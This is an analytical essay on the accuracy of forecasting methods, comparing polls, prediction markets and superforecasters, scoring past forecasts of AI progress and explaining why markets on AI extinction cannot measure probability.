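Here p is the average forecast and a is an exponent the researchers estimate from earlier questions. When a is 2, the formula turns 70% into 84%, the forecast the two people would have reached by pooling their evidence. If both had read the same newspaper article, they would have no separate evidence to pool, and the right exponent would be 1, which leaves the average unchanged. So the exponent should be smaller when forecasters already share information. Dana and colleagues used 2. The Good Judgment researchers later used 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for teams of superforecasters, who discussed questions with one another.

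Using recent statements and weighting forecasters by their record produced about 90% of the improvement in Dana and colleagues' poll, and extremizing produced the remaining 10%. They had chosen all the settings using earlier data, so the settings were not fitted to these 113 questions.

### What traders believed but the price missed

The fully weighted beliefs scored 7.5% better than the price. (Dana and colleagues report 12%, which does not match their own scores.) That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The average of beliefs and price scored no better than the beliefs alone, but it beat the price much more consistently, on 85% of the questions (p = 0.004). The traders' statements must therefore have contained information that the price did not.

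Traders could see the current price when they stated their beliefs, so this study tests adding a question to a market, not replacing the market with a poll. It also covers the same season as the 2017 study, so it is not an independent confirmation.

The information could be missing because traders deliberately held back, or because they were too cautious or too busy to buy as much as their beliefs justified. Dana and colleagues found that it did not come from people whose offers were not accepted, since adding those people's beliefs did not make the combined forecast more accurate. Traders had no incentive to lie about their beliefs, because the project gave them $250 gift cards for taking part, whatever their results.

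Beliefs were more accurate than prices in the first half of a question's life, scoring 0.232 against 0.271, but prices were slightly ahead in the second half, at 0.185 against 0.191. Dana and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the daily scores. They estimated that when buying and selling offers were close together, prices had an advantage of 0.042 just before a question resolved, and that this advantage shrank by 0.014 for every month that remained. This implies that beliefs were the better forecast when more than about three months remained. Prices were also less accurate when trading was thin. A gap of 20 points between the best buying and selling offers, on the market's price scale of 0 to 100, worsened their score by about 0.04.

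### Better people and a better market

By its fourth season, the Good Judgment Project had enough superforecasters to run both a market and a poll with them. Atanasov and colleagues compared these with a market and a poll of ordinary forecasters on 136 questions. The superforecaster groups had 122 and 139 members, and the ordinary groups had more than 400 each. The markets used Hanson's automated market maker.

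| Forecasters | Simple average of team poll | Weighted team poll | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.228 | 0.203 | 0.215 |
| Superforecasters | 0.166 | 0.156 | 0.173 |

Replacing ordinary forecasters with superforecasters improved the score by between 0.042 and 0.062, depending on the column. Weighting improved the poll by 0.025 for ordinary forecasters and 0.010 for superforecasters. The weighted polls beat the markets by 0.012 and 0.017, but chance could plausibly explain those differences. Atanasov and colleagues estimate the overall difference between polls and markets at 0.015, with a standard error of 0.010, so the true figure could be anywhere from a slight market advantage to a poll advantage of about 0.035. They estimate the effect of superforecasters at 0.045, with the same standard error, which is well above zero.

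The simple average of superforecasters' predictions was more accurate than the carefully weighted forecast of three times as many ordinary people. Using only two of the ten superforecaster teams, or 24 to 28 people, worsened the average score only from 0.166 to 0.176. Ordinary crowds were about as well calibrated, and the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happened.

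The superforecasters were not randomly assigned to the market or the poll. Of the 107 who had already been superforecasters the season before, 85 chose the poll, where they had worked until then. If the most motivated ones stayed with the poll, that may explain some of its small lead. Part of the lead also came from extremizing, which the researchers applied to polls but not to prices. When they applied the polls' exponent of 1.32 to the superforecaster market, its score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, close to the poll's 0.156. Dana and colleagues had found no benefit from extremizing their prices. Their market matched buyers with sellers, whereas an automated market maker can hold prices too near 50% if each order moves them only a little.

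The type of market mattered more than the choice between markets and polls. In the third season, the project randomly assigned 664 people to a market that matched buyers with sellers and 679 to one with an automated market maker. Over 147 questions, the automated market had an error score of 0.211, 14% lower than the other market's 0.245 (p = 0.024). Most of the difference came from questions with few traders and from the period soon after each question opened. The difference between market types probably explains why polls clearly beat markets in 2017, when they were compared with the less accurate type, but only tied in the later test.

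Polls had one clear advantage for organisers looking for good forecasters. Among ordinary participants, the correlation between a person's ranking in one season and the next was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, where a single large bet can greatly raise or lower a person's ranking. However, the very best traders did as well as other newly promoted superforecasters after moving to a poll.

Atanasov and colleagues declare no competing interests, but an earlier draft listed Atanasov's affiliation as Pytho, and two of the four authors co-founded Good Judgment Inc. The result reflects well on superforecasters, whom the company sells access to, though not obviously on the company's polls, which did not beat the market.

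### Does real money make markets more accurate?

A defender of markets can object that none of these traders risked any money. Cash stakes should make traders look harder for evidence and discourage uninformed people from trading. Atanasov conceded in Scientific American that a market might perform better with strong cash incentives and thousands of traders rather than hundreds.

Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, compared real-money prices from TradeSports with play-money prices from NewsFutures on American football games in the 2003–2004 season. They found that play money did as well as real money. NewsFutures, which employed Servan-Schreiber, ran play-money markets and so stood to benefit from this result. They suggested that two effects might cancel out. Real money gives people more reason to look for information, but it also gives the richest people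 the most influence, while in a play-money market people can only become rich by forecasting well.

Football is a poor test of the value of research, however, because nearly everyone has the same statistics and betting odds, so no method can do much better than another. Goel, Reeves and colleagues found in *Prediction Without Markets* (2010) that betting markets had only a tiny advantage over opinion polls across thousands of games, and that very simple statistical models were nearly as accurate as both.

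*Statistical tests of real‐money versus play‐money prediction markets* (Rosenbloom and Notz, 2006) found real-money markets significantly more accurate on events outside sports. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review from the research consultancy Arb, adds that the same study found little difference on sports and that a 2008 comparison on European soccer found none. The review calls this research inconclusive. The pattern fits the idea that money motivates traders to look for information, which helps only when there is information to find. In that respect, questions about AI resemble politics more than football. But the studies compared whole exchanges, which also differed in their users and rules, so money may not have caused the difference.

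The objection about thin trading has more support, since Dana and colleagues found that prices did worst when offers were far apart. But they also cite evidence that busy real-money markets can attract naive traders just as important news arrives, and that these traders can push prices further from the truth.

### Kalshi and Polymarket on interest rates

Kalshi and Polymarket now have the money and traders that the Good Judgment markets lacked. The best recent comparisons are on interest rates, where central banks announce decisions on a fixed schedule and other forecasts are easy to find.

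*Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026) compared Kalshi's forecasts of US inflation, unemployment and the Federal Reserve's interest rate with alternatives that included a New York Fed survey of market participants, the consensus of forecasters polled by Bloomberg, and interest rate futures. Diercks, Katz and Wright work for the Federal Reserve and universities, not for an exchange. Slashdot's *Kalshi Prediction Markets Match or Beat Traditional Forecasting Tools For Macro Indicators* describes the comparison. Kalshi did at least as well as the alternatives. On the day before every rate decision since 2022, Kalshi's traders gave the highest probability to the outcome that happened.

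That record is less impressive than it sounds, because officials have usually signaled their decision by the day before a meeting. Counting how often the favorite won also treats a 51% forecast and a 99% forecast as equally good. Kalshi's more useful advantage may be that its prices update continuously and cover a whole range of outcomes, while a survey gives a snapshot. Axios' *Kalshi prediction market data earns vote of confidence in Fed paper* (2026) presents the study as a credibility win for the industry, but the paper carries a notice that its conclusions are the authors' own and not the Federal Reserve Board's. DeFi Rate's *Federal Reserve Study Finds Kalshi Markets Rival Traditional Economic Forecast Tools* also cites an analysis from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, which found that prices on such markets may contain biases and are better read as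 indicators than as precise forecasts.

Good Judgment Inc. compared its own superforecasters with Polymarket after Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, called his exchange "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now". Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* covers 25 meetings of the US, European, British and Japanese central banks, and compares the probabilities each group gave for a rise, a cut and no change in interest rates. The superforecasters had a better average Brier score per meeting, 0.102 against Polymarket's 0.126, and the better score on 76% of the 1,756 days on which both had forecasts. Diercks and colleagues did not compare Kalshi with superforecasters.

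Karvetski is a data scientist at Good Judgment, and he gives no margin of error. The number of days makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the roughly 70 daily forecasts for a meeting all depend on one decision. Over 25 meetings, the gap adds up to 0.6 Brier points, which a single surprise could produce. If Polymarket averaged 80% for no change and 20% for a cut, the superforecasters averaged 50% for each, and the bank then cut rates, the difference on that meeting alone would be 0.78. The result still counts against Coplan's claim, which was not based on any comparison. Like the Good Judgment Project's experiments, it also suggests that a small group of proven forecasters can match a market, in this case one that uses real money.

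### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

One of the best-known claims about forecasting is that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than US intelligence analysts who could read classified material. The Washington Post columnist David Ignatius published it in November 2013, citing a participant in the project. Penn Today repeated it in 2017 as a finding about superforecasters' combined forecasts.

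The only detailed data come from a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament at IARPA, and colleagues. For 139 questions from late 2013 to mid-2014, they compared Good Judgment's forecasts with those of the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal market in which analysts traded with points. Good Judgment's best method had an error score of 0.15, which was 34.7% lower than the analysts' market's 0.23. Ignatius cannot have relied on those results, because fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when his column appeared. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at Good Judgment Inc., made this point but don't know what his source was.

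They also acknowledge that the study did not test superforecasters on their own. The winning method combined the forecasts of everyone in Good Judgment's polls, of whom superforecasters were a small minority. It gave more weight to people with good records, then moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. The analysts' forecast was a market price. So the 34.7% reflects differences in both the people and how their forecasts were combined.

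technicalities and colleagues tried to separate the two. Good Judgment's own prediction market, without superforecasters, did about as well as the analysts' market. The simple average of Good Judgment's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts. Both comparisons suggest that most of the advantage came from the weighting. Goldstein's team also chose the winning method after seeing the results, from among some twenty, although several others came within 2% of it. A further problem is the averaging of daily scores that Sempere and Lawsen criticized. It gave Good Judgment's poll forecasters an incentive to inflate early forecasts on some questions, while the analysts, who were trading for profit, had none.

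Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler reply with data from the following year, when a market of superforecasters did about as well as the same weighted poll. They reason that if the poll had beaten the analysts by 34.7%, a superforecaster market might have done so too. This is plausible, but it combines results from different years and different questions, and nobody has published a direct test.

The analysts' market also may not represent their normal work, because they chose which questions to trade on and may have traded outside their specialties. Stastny and Lehner's *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (2018) compared that market with 41 intelligence reports on more than 30 regions. The reports used words such as "likely", so the researchers had readers convert the statements into probabilities, and on that basis the market was more accurate. But the readers'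 average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362 for the same reports, and readers who were good forecasters themselves derived more accurate forecasts from them. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (2019), David Mandel replied that analysts had also chosen whether to join the market, so those who did may have been better forecasters than their colleagues.

A fair comparison of generalist forecasters with experts would give a crowd of each the same questions and combine their forecasts in the same way. technicalities and colleagues found only one study that did this, an unpublished one in which the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. The best published study they found, on public health, showed forecasters and health professionals performing about equally. They thought expertise might matter more in machine learning, but gave that conclusion only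 a 40% probability.

### Forecasting whether studies replicate

The SCORE program, run by the US defense department's research agency, DARPA, provided evidence from outside geopolitics. It asked two teams to estimate how likely about 3,000 claims from social science papers were to hold up if other researchers repeated the studies. One team, Replication Markets, had people trade on the claims. The other, repliCATS, led from the University of Melbourne, put people in small groups. Members read a paper and privately gave a probability with reasons, then saw the others' answers, discussed them and privately gave a second probability. The team averaged the second probabilities.

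The repliCATS groups record their reasons along with their estimates, whereas traders record only their trades. This does not seem to have made the groups less accurate. In a test on claims that other researchers had already tried to replicate, they correctly classified 84%. The best benchmark for markets comes from before SCORE. In 2021, Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled 103 replications from earlier projects and found that market prices had pointed the right way in 73% of them, and a simple survey of the traders, taken before trading began, in 71%. The 84% and the 73% come from different sets of claims, so they can't be used to rank the two methods. The gap between the markets and the survey is about two studies out of 103, so trading and surveying were again about equally accurate.

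### How far the results carry over to AI risk

The Good Judgment results are most useful for choosing forecasters. An organiser who has scored a few hundred people on ordinary questions will probably gain more by keeping the best twenty or thirty than by switching from a poll to a market. The results are also a reason to be cautious about markets that match buyers with sellers on thinly traded questions, as many AI contracts on Polymarket and Kalshi do.

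But the Good Judgment questions differ from those about AI risk in ways that affect weighting forecasters by record. Half of them closed within 82 days, and Atanasov and colleagues caution that long-term trends and rare events need separate study. Atanasov also needed about twenty resolved questions before he could tell which forecasters were good. A forecaster can build a record on elections and ceasefires, but nobody has shown that skill at those carries over to judging whether an AI system will cause a disaster. Polls' advantage over markets grew with the time left to resolution, but the data cover only months, so they don't show whether the advantage would hold on questions that run for decades.

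Extremizing could make forecasts of rare disasters much less accurate. Suppose a panel's average forecast of an AI catastrophe is 5%. The exponents of 1.32, 1.5 and 2 from the Good Judgment studies would lower it to 2%, 1.2% and 0.3%, because the formula assumes that everyone started from 50%. That is reasonable for a close election, but people start much lower for a rare disaster. If two panellists both began at 1%, and each found independent evidence that raised their estimate to 5%, then someone who had seen both pieces of evidence should believe about 22%. The formula with an exponent of 2 would give 0.3%. An organiser can't tell from the probabilities alone which correction is right, because that depends on where the panellists started and whether they relied on the same evidence.

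## How well each method has forecast AI progress

Researchers have scored far fewer forecasts about AI than about wars and elections. The results come from different people answering different questions in different years, so they show how each method did on its own questions but not how the methods compare.

### Metaculus and the 2019 questions

In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus for a forecasting tournament with prizes. The questions covered periods from six months to more than six years ahead, and 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the crowd forecast as it stood when each question closed.

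To test for bias, Prieto looked at where each true value fell within the range the crowd had forecast. If forecasts lean neither way, half the true values should land above the forecast's midpoint and a tenth in its top tenth. Taken together, the forecasts for the 69 questions passed this test, but only because errors in opposite directions canceled out. Scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for AI systems, came in higher than the crowd expected, while computing power and the number of new research papers came in lower. Economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly lower, though chance could explain that.

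Prieto doubted that the questions could support one reading of the results, that AI's abilities grew faster than expected while its effects on the world lagged. Some of the computing questions were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. Others were about the price of graphics chips, which rose sharply because of pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Counts of new papers over six months depend heavily on conference deadlines. Benchmarks were the only category that directly measured what AI could do, and Prieto was 80% confident that the crowd had underestimated progress on them.

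The forecasts were also not very informative. Prieto used a logarithmic score on which a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the whole range gets zero, and each extra point means twice as much probability on the true value. Forecasts on the AI questions averaged 0.70, or about 1.6 times the probability of an even spread. The average for all such questions on Metaculus was 2.17, or about 4.5 times. Peter Mühlbacher, a Metaculus employee, objected that the comparison was unfair because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on the site. Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat. Even so, the prize money did not obviously improve the forecasts. Leading Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts had averaged 1.77 on an earlier set of AI questions, though only 11 of those questions had numeric answers.

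The same questions ran at the same time on Hypermind, another forecasting site. Comparing the two sites would have been useful, but Prieto scored only the Metaculus forecasts.

### The 2022 tournament, three years later

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and domain experts forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI advances that later occurred.

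| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off in every row of the table. Across all the resolved questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

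Other technologies progressed less than forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, when superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. So the forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate. Their better record on AI may therefore be partly due to a general optimism that suited a fast-moving field.

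Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that the median beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no meaningful correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and how likely they thought long-term catastrophes were.

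### A survey of people who expected fast progress

In its 2025 survey, the website AI Digest asked readers to forecast AI progress through the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, helped analyze the 421 responses. Half of the respondents expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that these machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most said they had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less.

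| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 matches human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

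These are good forecasts, given how far the scores had to move, though some respondents had newer scores to work from. Around the time of the survey, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%, and the organisers updated the reference figures some weeks after the survey opened.

Respondents did less well on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual rate of $16 billion, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold even from the true figure. Respondents also overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%.

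Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models, giving a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time, but three questions are too few to judge the respondents' accuracy. A fourth question, about persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

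Respondents who thought human-level machines were close made bolder benchmark forecasts than the rest, but were no more accurate.

### The expert panel's misses

The LEAP panel's best-known miss was on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. In a survey from November 20 to December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

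The five-year progress forecast looks badly wrong because it came true within weeks, but the hard set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out below the post. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. This raised the best single score from 7% to 33%, but the share of problems that at least one model could solve rose only from 20% to 33%. The median also doesn't show how much the panel disagreed, since a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

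Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to the panel, found that other forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he reports that he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists expected. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters thought that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours. AI reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annual revenue by the end of the year, and they passed $100 billion by July.

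Todd chose these examples to support his argument that nearly everyone was too cautious. He also reports forecasts that proved accurate, including the common view that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

### Who expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem?

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution to each of seven famous problems. Over the next 26 years only one was solved, by the Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman. Then AI solved two within three months. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 of its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours (Daily Baltic, *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*, 2026). On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis,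 a conjecture about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. He released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step (Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the proof passed this check.

Few forecasters had thought this likely so soon. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd, whose own estimate was a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In July 2025, traders on the play-money market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* put the chance at 31%. LEAP began asking its panel the following month, and its *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts and 58 superforecasters.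 The median expert gave a 20.4% chance by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 20.5%. For 2040, Murphy and colleagues report an expert median of 60%.

Forecasters kept underestimating AI progress until just before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the problems that year. Metaculus's forecast date for the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s as late as July and around 2035 just before the announcement. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) cautions that many people had not updated their entries, so the crowd's real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

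Low forecasts of AI progress have sometimes been right. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a question by clearthis and Caracoa, 73 Metaculus forecasters gave AI a 1% chance of solving one before July 2025, and it did not. On another question, from isinlor (2020), forecasters in November 2025 gave a 38% chance that AI would be the one to solve the next Millennium Prize Problem.

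The scores for these forecasts depend heavily on the question's exact terms. LEAP's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, and the institute waits at least two years after publication in a qualifying outlet. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster and co-author of LEAP's research, explained in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave a 2% probability for 2027 because of this rule. He will get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004, even though AI did what he was forecasting more than a year before the deadline. The question for 2030 could still resolve either way. The institute took seven years after Perelman published his proof to declare the conditions met, and the same delay would now run to 2033. Alpöge had also not published a conventional paper when he announced his proof, so the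 two-year wait may not have started.

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) has different requirements. The AI must settle one of the problems while "operating independently", and the work must appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In August 2025, the median forecast was August 2035. By June 2026 it had slipped to December 2035, with only 17 forecasters taking part. A proof that a mathematician found with Claude might not count, so the clearest misses are the 5% for 2026 and the forecast for the Riemann hypothesis.

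### What real-money prices add

Most AI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, such as those on which company will have the top model, have short deadlines. Few are about how capable AI will be in several years, so these markets barely overlap with the questions above.

Kalshi did have a contract on P versus NP, another Millennium problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Within about a week of the Riemann proof, the price of a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. Having money at stake had led traders to react quickly to the news, but not to anticipate it. Mowshowitz thought the old price was too low and the jump an overreaction. He also thought that traders were paying too much, at 16 cents on the dollar, for a verified answer within 37 days, and that the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low to make sense beside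 the others.

The broad evidence on calibration is better. *The knowability of the future* covers about one million resolved contracts on four platforms and finds that events happened about as often as the prices implied. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) notes that the researchers also found systematic errors in some important areas. Blizovsky's *Tel Aviv University Study* (2026), in the Israeli science magazine Hayadan, reports that technology was one of them and that forecasts there were too high, whereas forecasts of AI benchmarks were too low. These findings can be compatible because technology covers far more than AI, and because a contract on whether a company will launch something by June depends on whether the launch is delayed, while a benchmark question is about how good the best system will be.

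*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found, using data from Kalshi and Polymarket, that calibration depends on the subject, the time left until the contract resolves and the size of trades. Prices on politics, for instance, were too close to 50%. This is another reason not to apply an overall calibration figure to AI contracts. Anyone who wanted to correct an AI contract's price would need the record for AI contracts with similar deadlines.

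### The wrong comparison, or the wrong curve

Mayland's account of his Millennium forecast shows how a careful person could go wrong. He first noted that the problems were about a century old on average and that mathematicians had solved one. That gives a sensible base rate for human mathematicians but no information about machines. He also considered AI's results on mathematics tests, but wasn't sure how relevant they were because the prize problems require deep thought over long periods.

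Mayland forecast 40% for 2030, about double the panel's median. He was influenced most by a remark from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, although a rival company solved it first. Mayland was surprised that other panellists had not given the remark more weight, and suggested that some had never seen it, because "we aren't all forecasting on the same information". Sharing reasons before the forecasts were final might have improved them.

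Forecasters often misjudge benchmark progress because scores tend to start slowly, rise steeply and flatten near 100%. Suppose the odds of solving a problem, meaning successes divided by failures, double every six months. A score of 2% then becomes 4%, 7.5%, 14%, 25% and 40%. Someone who sees the first three figures and adds 3.5 points every six months will predict about 18% where the answer is 40%. Todd attributes part of his own error to this pattern. The pattern also fits the Cybench forecasts, since Epoch AI found that many respondents who explained their answers had simply called the benchmark hard and had not extended its trend. It fits the overestimate on SWE-bench too, where some respondents expected a steep climb almost to the ceiling but scores leveled off sooner.

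Forecasting is still difficult with the right curve, as FrontierMath shows. If forecasters at the end of 2025 had measured growth from the 2% of late 2024 and assumed the odds would grow by the same factor again, they would have predicted 96% for the end of 2026. Measuring from o3's 24%, which came only weeks after the 2%, would have given 60%. AI had reached 94% by September 2026, so the first forecast was excellent and the second was much too low, though they differed only in whether o3 was treated as part of the trend or as a fluke.

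Todd faced the same choice in early 2025, when AI had been improving faster for about a year and nobody knew whether that would last. He often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is a reasonable way to handle uncertainty, but the forecast will look wrong if either trend continues. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, adds that people who took such trend lines seriously forecast AI's abilities well but its political and cultural effects much less well.

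### Errors that everyone shares

Averaging many forecasts removes errors that differ between people, but not errors they share. Suppose each forecaster's error has a shared part, typically 10 percentage points, and a personal part, typically 20. One person's forecast would typically be off by about 22 points. The average of 100 people's forecasts would be off by about 10, and adding more people would hardly help. The close agreement between LEAP's experts (20.4%) and superforecasters (20.5%) may reflect a shared way of thinking about the problem more than two independent confirmations.

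Neither payment nor discussion seems to have removed the error that forecasters share. Metaculus paid prizes, but its crowd still underestimated progress on benchmarks. So did the participants in the 2022 tournament, who argued with one another. LEAP pays for participation, accuracy and good rationales, and its panel also underestimated progress. In principle a market should do better, because a trader who spots everyone else's mistake can profit from it, but this only works if some trader spots it. AI forecasters have made the same kind of error. Claude gave a 0.05% chance that the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved within a 40-day window in which it was, and dismissed anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated.

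The AI Digest respondents forecast benchmark results most accurately, and they differed from the other groups mainly in already expecting AI to advance quickly. This is limited evidence that the choice of forecasters matters more than how organisers pay them, because the respondents had to forecast just one year ahead, and those among them who believed most strongly in fast progress were no more accurate than the rest.

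### Are there enough misses to prove a fault?

Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a field where methods that work elsewhere fail. He also reports that some experts see no special problem. Their position is stronger than the long list of failed forecasts suggests, because many of them have the same cause.

Better language models drove progress on all four AI results in the 2022 tournament, so the results were not independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. No competent forecaster should be that unlucky. If the results were instead bound to happen together, the chance of all four could be as high as that of the least likely one, which is 2.3% (1 in 43) for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. A good forecaster will occasionally meet a 1 in 43 surprise, especially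 in a tournament that also covered wars, diseases and climate.

The timing of resolutions also exaggerates the fault. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether something will happen within five years, and each event has a true probability of 20%. After two years, about eight of the events have happened and their questions have resolved, while the other 92 are still open. Anyone who scores only the resolved questions will find that events with a forecast of 20% happened every time. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measures the effect on 2,018 Metaculus events. Including the 35 that happened before their scheduled resolution date made events look 1.47 percentage points more frequent for any given forecast.

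That is small for the site as a whole, but lists of AI misses are full of such cases. The Olympiad question resolved in 2025 because AI won gold, and the Millennium problems attracted attention because AI solved them. A forecast of AI progress can be proved too low at any time but can't be proved too high until its deadline, and several forecasts on Todd's list were for the end of 2026 or later.

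The bias does not affect the AI Digest survey, because all its questions had the same end date. Four of the survey's five benchmark results were above the median forecast, two of them only slightly. If each result were equally likely to be above or below the median, at least four would be above it by chance about 19% of the time.

Older evidence is mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back at a 2016 survey in which 352 AI experts predicted when machines would reach 32 milestones, and on a first overall reading judges the predictions "just right". An analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions in 2021 found weak signs that forecasters had expected AI to progress faster than it did. These results make it hard to argue that people always underestimate AI. There is much better evidence that, since about 2021, they have underestimated how fast it would improve on benchmarks and mathematics.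 Prieto expected forecasters to learn from the early misses, but the forecasts of 2025 and 2026 suggest that many had not learned enough.

Other questions from the 2022 tournament resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts gave it 9%.

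## Forecasting AI catastrophe when no bet can pay out in time

The usual ways of paying forecasters for accuracy don't work for human extinction, because nobody will learn in time whether today's estimates of the risk were right. By contrast, people who doubted that AI would soon prove the Riemann hypothesis learned within months that they were wrong.

### What an extinction price would measure

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI drives humanity extinct by the end of 2100, and Yes shares trade at 5 cents. That price can't be read as a 5% probability, because nobody would be alive to collect on a winning Yes share. A trader might buy at 5 cents hoping to sell at 8 after an alarming headline, but then she is only forecasting how other traders will react.

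People who think 5 cents is too high a price for a Yes share have little reason to correct it. A sceptic who buys No at 95 cents receives $1 at the end of 2100, 74 years from now, a return of about 0.07% a year. A bond paying 4% would turn the same 95 cents into about $17.30. Even someone certain that humanity will survive should pay no more than 5.5 cents for a No share, unless she expects to resell it. A sceptic who planned to hold No until 2100 would therefore do better with the bond at any Yes price below about 94 cents.

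The probability of extinction should not affect a trader's choice between the bond and the No share. Both are worthless if humanity dies out, so the trader need only compare them in futures where humanity survives, and in all of those the No share pays exactly $1. A trader who puts the risk at 40% should therefore make the same choice as one who puts it at zero.

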